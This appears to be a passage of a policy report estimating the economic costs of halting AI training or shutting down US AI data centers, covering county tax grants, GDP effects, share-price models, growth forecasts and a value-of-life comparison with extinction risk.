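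A grant like New York's could replace lost tax revenue for a fixed term. Suppose a national government covers 80 percent of the loss for the county without an abatement in the first year, then 60, 40 and 20 percent in the next three years. If the expected tax follows the depreciation schedule above, the grants total about $421 million, or 1.1 percent of the cost of building the campus. The county would have to cover the remaining $60 million in the first year, rising to $123 million in the fifth. At the same rate, grants for all 26 gigawatts of US AI capacity would cost about $11 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, since many sites have abatements or lower tax rates.

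The tax grant would do little for a county with an 85 percent tax abatement and a large debt. The government could offer each county either the grant or help with payments on debt for public works built for the site. This help should exclude debt issued after a cut-off date, as with compensation for owners.

Early reuse depends on the land and the grid connection. A county could ask the utility to reserve part of the campus's connection for a new employer for, say, two years, if somebody pays for the upkeep. This may conflict with the security aim of removing power equipment so that nobody can restart the cluster. Officials could keep the substation but remove the power and cooling systems built for AI racks. Counties would find it harder to attract employers if many sites came onto the market together, because they would compete for the same few factories and ordinary data centers.

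Local control matters because a distant government may choose projects that look good but do little for the places that lost revenue. Unlike Virginia, West Virginia spreads tax from certified data centers among county governments across the state and several state funds, according to the West Virginia State Treasurer's Office. This makes the host county less dependent on data centers but leaves it less money to save. A sensible compromise would be to pay tax grants directly to the host county and school district, and have a regional body handle larger projects that a county with a small staff could not manage.

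### Would places that voted against data centers gain?

A closure might please the communities that voted against data centers in November, because it would stop the noise and ease the demand for water and power. Where data centers received large tax abatements, those benefits might be worth the lost revenue.

But closing an operating campus is different from blocking a proposed one, because the community has already built roads and pipes for it. A community that blocks a proposal avoids that construction and gives up only future revenue.

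Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher in Loudoun, told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop the data centers. That is 26 to 39 percent of what NetChoice and Rizer say data centers save a homeowner there. Their estimates may be too high, and shutting down only the AI clusters would cost homeowners less than losing every data center, so $1,500 might cover the increase, though her neighbors may not all be willing to pay it.

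Opponents of data centers also say that state tax exemptions cost Virginia much more than the sites pay in property tax. The Belfer Center says the state's sales tax exemption saved data center companies $928 million in fiscal year 2023, and cites a projection of more than $1.6 billion a year. Closing the sites would not bring in that money, because companies that stop buying servers owe no sales tax on them. Virginia would gain more by ending the exemption while the sites stayed open, unless the companies then bought equipment for sites in other states instead.

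## Estimating the cost to the whole economy

Estimates of a shutdown's cost range from tens of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about how much AI will contribute to the economy. The rest comes from counting overlapping losses more than once.

### Four costs that people add together

| Cost | What disappears | Is it a real loss? |
|---|---|---|
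| Investment spending | Work on new clusters | Yes, while workers and machines stand idle |
| AI services | What existing clusters do for their users | Yes |
| Asset prices | Market value of AI companies and their suppliers | Mostly a forecast of the other losses |
| Future growth | Output that later AI would have added | Yes, though a temporary halt delays part of it |

Economists call a payment a transfer if it moves money between people without changing how much the country produces. Severance for electricians, tax grants to counties and compensation for owners are all transfers, because taxpayers lose what the recipients gain. A government has to budget for them, but they don't belong in the total cost to the economy.

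The easiest mistake is to count both a cluster's lost value and its lost services. In a general closure, the owners and lenders of the hypothetical campus would lose $22.3 billion, about what its next three years of income would be worth today. The campus is valuable only for what it can earn, so these are two measures of the same loss, and adding them would roughly double the estimated cost.

When share prices fall, part of the seller's loss is the buyer's gain, because a saver who buys after the fall gets the same future profits for less money. A fall damages the wider economy when people who feel poorer spend less, or when banks with large AI exposure stop lending to healthy companies.

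### Lost investment spending

Gross domestic product, or GDP, measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up spending and then subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $3 million server rack from a Mexican factory, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, so US GDP stays the same. If the company stops buying racks, US GDP also stays the same. Mexico and the countries that made the parts bear the loss.

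Carpinelli and colleagues attribute about 67 percent of the cost of data center space built for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips to the rack itself, 3 percent to land, and the remaining 30 percent to buildings, power, cooling and other items. To estimate the American share, the table applies these percentages to the $470 billion a year that US investment in AI data centers had reached in early 2026. The portion of each category made in the United States is an assumption.

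| Item | Spending | Share made in the US | US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $315 billion | 5–40% | $16–126 billion |
| Buildings, power, cooling and other items | $141 billion | 70–90% | $99–127 billion |
| Land | $14 billion | None, since nobody produces it | None |
| Total | $470 billion | | $115–253 billion |

The range for servers is wide because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. The accounts may also leave out some of the profit that Nvidia and other American designers make on chips that foreign factories produce. Even at the top of the range, only a little over half of the spending is American output.

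Some of the workers and money would then move to other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that AI is already pulling resources away from the rest of the economy. He cites the shortage of construction workers and notes that investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. The 10-year Treasury rate has also risen by about one percentage point in the past year. Many analysts attribute most of that rise to AI borrowing, though Baker has doubts. If the analysts are right, a halt would lower mortgage rates and help homebuilders hire some of the electricians the halt put out of work.

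The same weakness may also mean that other companies are cutting back because they see few good opportunities. If so, they won't expand just because labor is available. An analyst at the research firm Pantheon calls the decline outside AI "worryingly broad-based" (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*).

If between a quarter and three-quarters of the lost output reappears elsewhere within a year, the net loss is $29–190 billion. If every dollar of lost income also cuts other spending by 50 cents, the top of the range rises to $285 billion. In an economy of about $33.5 trillion, a loss of $29–285 billion is between 0.1 and 0.9 percent of GDP in the first year. The loss should shrink after that as more people find other work.

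The world as a whole has no imports to subtract, and the $189–299 billion of foreign content in the servers would be lost sales for Taiwan, South Korea, Mexico and other suppliers. Neil Shearing of the research firm Capital Economics expects an AI retreat to hurt equipment-supplying economies such as Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

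### Why AI's share of US growth shrinks

These losses look small given claims that AI drives most American growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025 as a whole. Gizmodo (2026) reports both figures.

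Most of the difference comes from imports. Furman's figure includes investment in equipment that companies bought abroad. The next table shows how subtracting imported equipment changes four other estimates.

| Source | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | Over 1 point of growth | Almost 0.3 points |
| Federal Reserve economists | First quarter of 2026 | About 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
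| ING, a Dutch bank | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Menzie Chinn, an economist | Third quarter of 2026 | Equal to AI imports | About zero |

The Federal Reserve's method comes from *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), and the figures come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent that quarter, so 0.73 points is about a third of growth. ING's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) finds a similar share. Chinn's result is in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

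Some analysts make the opposite mistake: they subtract imports of AI equipment from growth but overlook that the same equipment also counts as investment, which adds about as much as the imports subtract. US growth reached 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, cites an estimate that these imports subtracted about 1.5 points and concludes that AI is holding growth back.

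AI investment's share of economic growth is a poor guide to the cost of a halt, because growth depends on the change in investment. Suppose AI investment doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of GDP in one year. Before subtracting imports, that adds 0.7 points to growth. If investment stays at 1.4 percent the next year, it adds almost nothing, although just as many people work on it. If it then stops completely, it subtracts 1.4 points. AI could therefore contribute nothing to growth in the quarter before a halt that does considerable damage.

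Investment is also only part of AI's contribution. Carpinelli and colleagues made a second estimate, based on what technology industries produce, of 0.5 percentage points of growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40 percent of all growth in those six months. It includes the services data centers sell as well as the work of building them, but it also covers much technology other than AI.

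### The telecom collapse after 2000

The United States has been through a sudden fall in technology investment before. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. Their capital spending fell from almost $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003. At its peak, this spending was about 1.2 percent of GDP, close to the 1.4 percent for AI investment in early 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78 percent of its value, and WorldCom, a large telephone company, went bankrupt with more than $100 billion in assets.

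The recession that followed was mild. GDP fell by only about 0.3 percent in 2001, partly because the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent that year. Jobs recovered much more slowly, and unemployment rose from 3.9 percent at the end of 2000 to 6.3 percent in mid-2003.

Caldwell (2026), in *Could an AI Spending Crunch Cause a Recession?*, expects an AI slowdown to be even milder and thinks the Federal Reserve should be able to offset the lost demand. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the third quarter, which would give the Fed some room to cut rates. Capital Economics also considers a recession unlikely, as long as demand for AI services stays firm.

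These forecasts fit a halt to training much better than a general closure. Telecom spending took three years to halve, while an order could stop AI construction within weeks. The fiber also stayed in the ground, and later owners bought it cheaply and used it for decades. A general closure would forbid companies to sell AI services regardless of demand, and lower interest rates could not replace those services.

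### Lost AI services

GDP is a poor measure of what AI services are worth. According to Knightley, only 2–3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month, which comes to around $1 billion a year. Businesses buy far more, but their purchases are a cost of making other products, so GDP doesn't count them separately. GDP also leaves out the benefit to people who use free chatbots.

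There are two rough ways to estimate the annual loss. The first uses productivity. UK firms estimate that AI has raised theirs by about 0.5 percent, and the same percentage of US GDP is about $170 billion. The second uses what customers pay. If the 26 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States earned just enough to cover its cost, at $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, users would pay about $220 billion a year. That is closer to a minimum, since people rarely pay more for something than it is worth to them. If the services are worth twice their price to users, the loss is $440 billion.

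The estimate could be higher. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent a rack of 72 chips. At those prices, the campus could earn $44–68 billion a year, at least five times its yearly cost. But large customers negotiate discounts, and list prices would fall if every owner tried to rent out chips at those rates.

Halting training would cause little of this loss. It might make AI services cheaper for a while, as chips moved from training to inference.

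### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

Share prices would react to expectations of the future as much as to the services AI provides today. In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of that reaction. He built it partly because he was concerned about his own investments, and he expects to support a pause by the time one is politically feasible.

In the model, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI improves at a fifth of its normal speed. After the pause, regulation limits progress to half of what it would otherwise have been. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, immediately falls by 27.8 percent.

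| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Leading AI developers | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

McCluskey estimates that the share prices of companies outside AI would recover almost completely within a year, because he assumes that investors will overreact at first and that some will have to sell shares to repay loans. He also tested how the immediate fall depends on his other assumptions.

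| Assumption | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Share of AI's value that needs new training runs | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| Both of these together | 18.9% | 35.9% |
| Progress after the pause (75% or 30% of the unregulated rate) | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Growth in computing (40% or 80% a year) | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| Length of the pause (one or four years) | 27.5% | 29.6% |
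| Number of easy tasks left for AI to take over | 27.1% | 28.4% |

Extending the pause from one year to four adds only about two percentage points to the predicted fall, so most of the loss must come from the initial panic and from slower progress after the pause ends. The model is therefore a poor guide to a short pause after which development resumes at full speed.

The results also depend on McCluskey's assumption that, without a pause, GDP growth would gradually rise to 30 percent a year by 2040. If the growth rate rose in a straight line from 2 percent today, the economy would be almost nine times its present size by then. AI revenue would grow from $350 billion in 2025 to about $200 trillion in 2040, six times current US GDP. About 70 percent of the revenue lost to the pause, before discounting, would be lost in the last three years, 2038 to 2040.

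McCluskey presents the 30 percent mainly as his guess at what investors will believe in 2028, and none of his published tests varies it. If investors expected growth closer to normal, AI shares would be cheaper before the pause and could lose less value.

The model's "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion can't be right. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and the four AI sectors together are worth $37 trillion before the pause. The model's figure for the total market loss is only $20.02 trillion. The $839.51 trillion is almost exactly 7.5 times the model's estimate of AI revenue lost through 2040, which is $111.93 trillion in today's money. Investors sometimes value a company at a multiple of one year's sales, and the model seems to have applied such a multiple to the sum of 13 years' sales, which would count the same future income many times over.

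The $20 trillion figure is more useful for estimating how much a market fall could reduce spending. *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) cites a recent study that found people spend about 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. Knightley assumes 1.5 cents, because richer households own most shares and spend less of their gains. At these rates, a $20 trillion loss would cut consumer spending by $300–540 billion a year, more than the whole loss from stopping investment. A $3 trillion fall, like November's, would cut it by $45–81 billion.

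Even a pause in the market's rise could noticeably slow economic growth. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth had stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point lower.

### What a year's delay would cost

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so much that they can support almost any conclusion about a pause. One of the lowest recent figures comes from the Bank of England, though it measures past gains and is not a forecast. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which found that UK firms think AI has raised their productivity by around 0.5 percent over three years. The Bank converts this to 0.1–0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024.

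AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts for the next decade and traces their differences to three questions:

- **Which tasks can AI do?** Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks it will mostly handle tasks with clear measures of success, which limits its reach to about 5 percent of output. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia thinks it will gradually learn harder ones too.
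- **How quickly can businesses use it?** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects licensing, liability and regulation to slow adoption. Goldman Sachs expects profits to overcome most of these obstacles.
- **Can AI produce new ideas?** If it can do research, the number of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of chips, and growth could keep accelerating.

The article puts the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates at 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's growth rate for one year. On a yearly basis, the gap is more than 200-fold.

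The next table shows what a one-year delay would cost the United States under each estimate. It assumes that GDP grows by 2 percent a year without AI, that AI adds nothing during the delay, and that its full contribution then resumes. If AI adds g to annual growth, the cost over ten years is:

Cost = GDP × g × ((1.02 + g)¹⁰ − 1) ÷ (0.02 + g)

| Estimate | Growth AI adds per year | Cost in the first year | Cost over ten years |
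|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | $24 billion | $0.3 trillion |
| Bank of England (UK firms) | 0.15 points | $50 billion | $0.6 trillion |
| OECD | 0.5 points | $168 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | $503 billion | $5.9 trillion |
| Korinek's fastest scenario | 16 points | $5.4 trillion | $126 trillion |
| Growth of 30% a year | 28 points | $9.4 trillion | $400 trillion |

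The Bank's figure is probably too low as a forecast. Soto and colleagues point out that the benefits of earlier general technologies appeared years after the investment, and that most firms still make little use of AI. But their comparison of industries found no clear sign that those most exposed to AI had outperformed the rest. These data mostly cover models older and weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026.

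The table also overstates the cost of a training halt, because companies would still be learning to use existing models. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, lists some sources of progress that could continue, such as better software around the models, new ways of organizing work and light retraining. He had seen no great analysis of how much progress these would preserve. McCluskey's middle assumption is that half of AI's contribution needs new training runs, in which case a training halt would cost half as much as the table shows.

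### Would a halt stop most future growth?

Some opponents of a pause go further and argue that halting AI would amount to halting technology in general. They compare pausing AI in the 2020s to pausing electricity in 1880. They start from standard growth models, in which machines that can replace human labor raise growth rates tenfold or more, and conclude that AI would account for nearly all new inventions and improvements in living standards. Supporters of a pause often say they favor technology with one exception, but on this view the exception would eventually cover almost all new technology.

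One reply is that existing AI could support much faster economic growth. If general AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, engineers could still put it into robots and factories, and some supporters of this view expect growth above 5 percent a year. Pauses also don't stop all development, so AI would probably keep improving somewhat.

Critics of that reply doubt that robots will spread so quickly. They also note that most pause proposals restrict chips, which robot developers need too. Robotics depends more on data about the physical world than on computing power, but developers produce some of that data in simulations that use a lot of chips. A halt could include exemptions for robotics like those the draft treaty offers for self-driving cars, though inspectors would then have to check that developers weren't using the exemptions to train general models.

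The electricity comparison is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a two-year pause, because electricity would still have transformed the twentieth century if it had arrived two years later. The argument also depends on AI replacing most human labor, and AI capable of that is what supporters of a halt fear most. Someone who accepts the highest growth forecasts should expect a larger loss from a delay, but may also have more reason to think AI is dangerous.

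Some of these opponents add that AI systems may one day have interests of their own, so a halt would also be a loss for minds that don't exist yet. None of the estimates above includes this loss, and there is no accepted way to measure it.

### Three cases

The next table combines the ranges for the United States. It assumes that a training halt stops half of AI investment and that half of AI's contribution to growth depends on new training. For permanent decommissioning, it assumes that nothing replaces the closed clusters. The growth figures range from Acemoglu's estimate to Goldman Sachs's and exclude forecasts of faster growth.

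| Cost | Two-year halt to training | Two-year shutdown | Permanent decommissioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, first year | $15–140 billion | $30–285 billion | $30–285 billion |
| AI services, first year | Little or none | $170–440 billion | $170–440 billion |
| Consumer spending after share prices fall, first year | $45–540 billion | $45–540 billion | $45–540 billion |
| Total, first year | $60–680 billion | $0.25–1.3 trillion | $0.25–1.3 trillion |
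| Share of GDP | 0.2–2.0% | 0.7–3.8% | 0.7–3.8% |
| Growth, yearly loss by the tenth year | $30–680 billion | $60 billion–1.4 trillion | $0.3–6.4 trillion |

These estimates include the fall in share prices only through its effect on spending, to avoid counting the other losses twice. That effect would probably be larger in a shutdown than in a training halt, but no published model estimates it. Lower interest rates could offset part of the lost spending, while a banking crisis could push the first-year cost above these ranges.

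Temporary and permanent shutdowns have similar costs in the first year. If the country restarts its clusters after two years, its economy stays a fixed distance behind where it would have been, but if it decommissions them permanently, the gap grows every year. By the tenth year of a permanent shutdown, GDP would be 0.7 to 14 percent lower than with AI, and the country would also still lack the services it had before the shutdown. In Korinek's fastest scenario, the yearly loss would reach $134 trillion, four times today's GDP.

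### What a lower risk of extinction is worth

Whether a halt is worth these costs depends on the danger it would avoid. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has proposed a way to compare the two (Gilson, 2026). US agencies generally value a statistical life at $10 million when they set health and safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one person's death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $86,000.

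For 340 million Americans, a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth $34 trillion, or about a year of GDP. The smallest reduction that justifies a policy is therefore:

Reduction in risk = cost of the policy ÷ (340 million × $10 million)

The highest estimate of the cost of a two-year training halt is about $7 trillion over ten years, including two years of weaker spending and the lost growth. Dividing that by $3,400 trillion gives 0.2 percentage points, so on this method the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction from, say, 5 percent to 4.8 percent. At the lowest estimate, a reduction of 0.01 points would be enough. If AI would otherwise raise growth to 30 percent a year, the halt would have to lower the risk by about 12 points.

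Jones used the method to estimate how much the United States should spend on reducing AI risk. He ran 10 million simulations with different values for the danger, its timing and the effectiveness of the spending. The best amount averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending didn't reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP to slow COVID-19, which killed around 0.3 percent of those infected.

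The method's weakest input is how much a halt would lower the risk. Nobody has measured this, and a halt could even raise the risk if it let a less careful country take the lead. Jones's result also doesn't show that a halt is better than other measures. If safety research or a tax on chips could reduce the risk by the same amount for less, a halt would be wasteful even if it passed the test above.

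The $10 million figure also may not apply here. Economists derive it largely from how people respond to small risks, such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs, and nobody knows whether it holds for a risk to everyone at once. Counting people in other countries and future generations would raise the estimated value of a halt.

A delay would look less valuable if the estimate counted the people AI might save. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a one-year delay postponed treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 300,000 more people would die. At $10 million per life, that would add $3 trillion to the cost of the delay, and the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to offset that amount alone.
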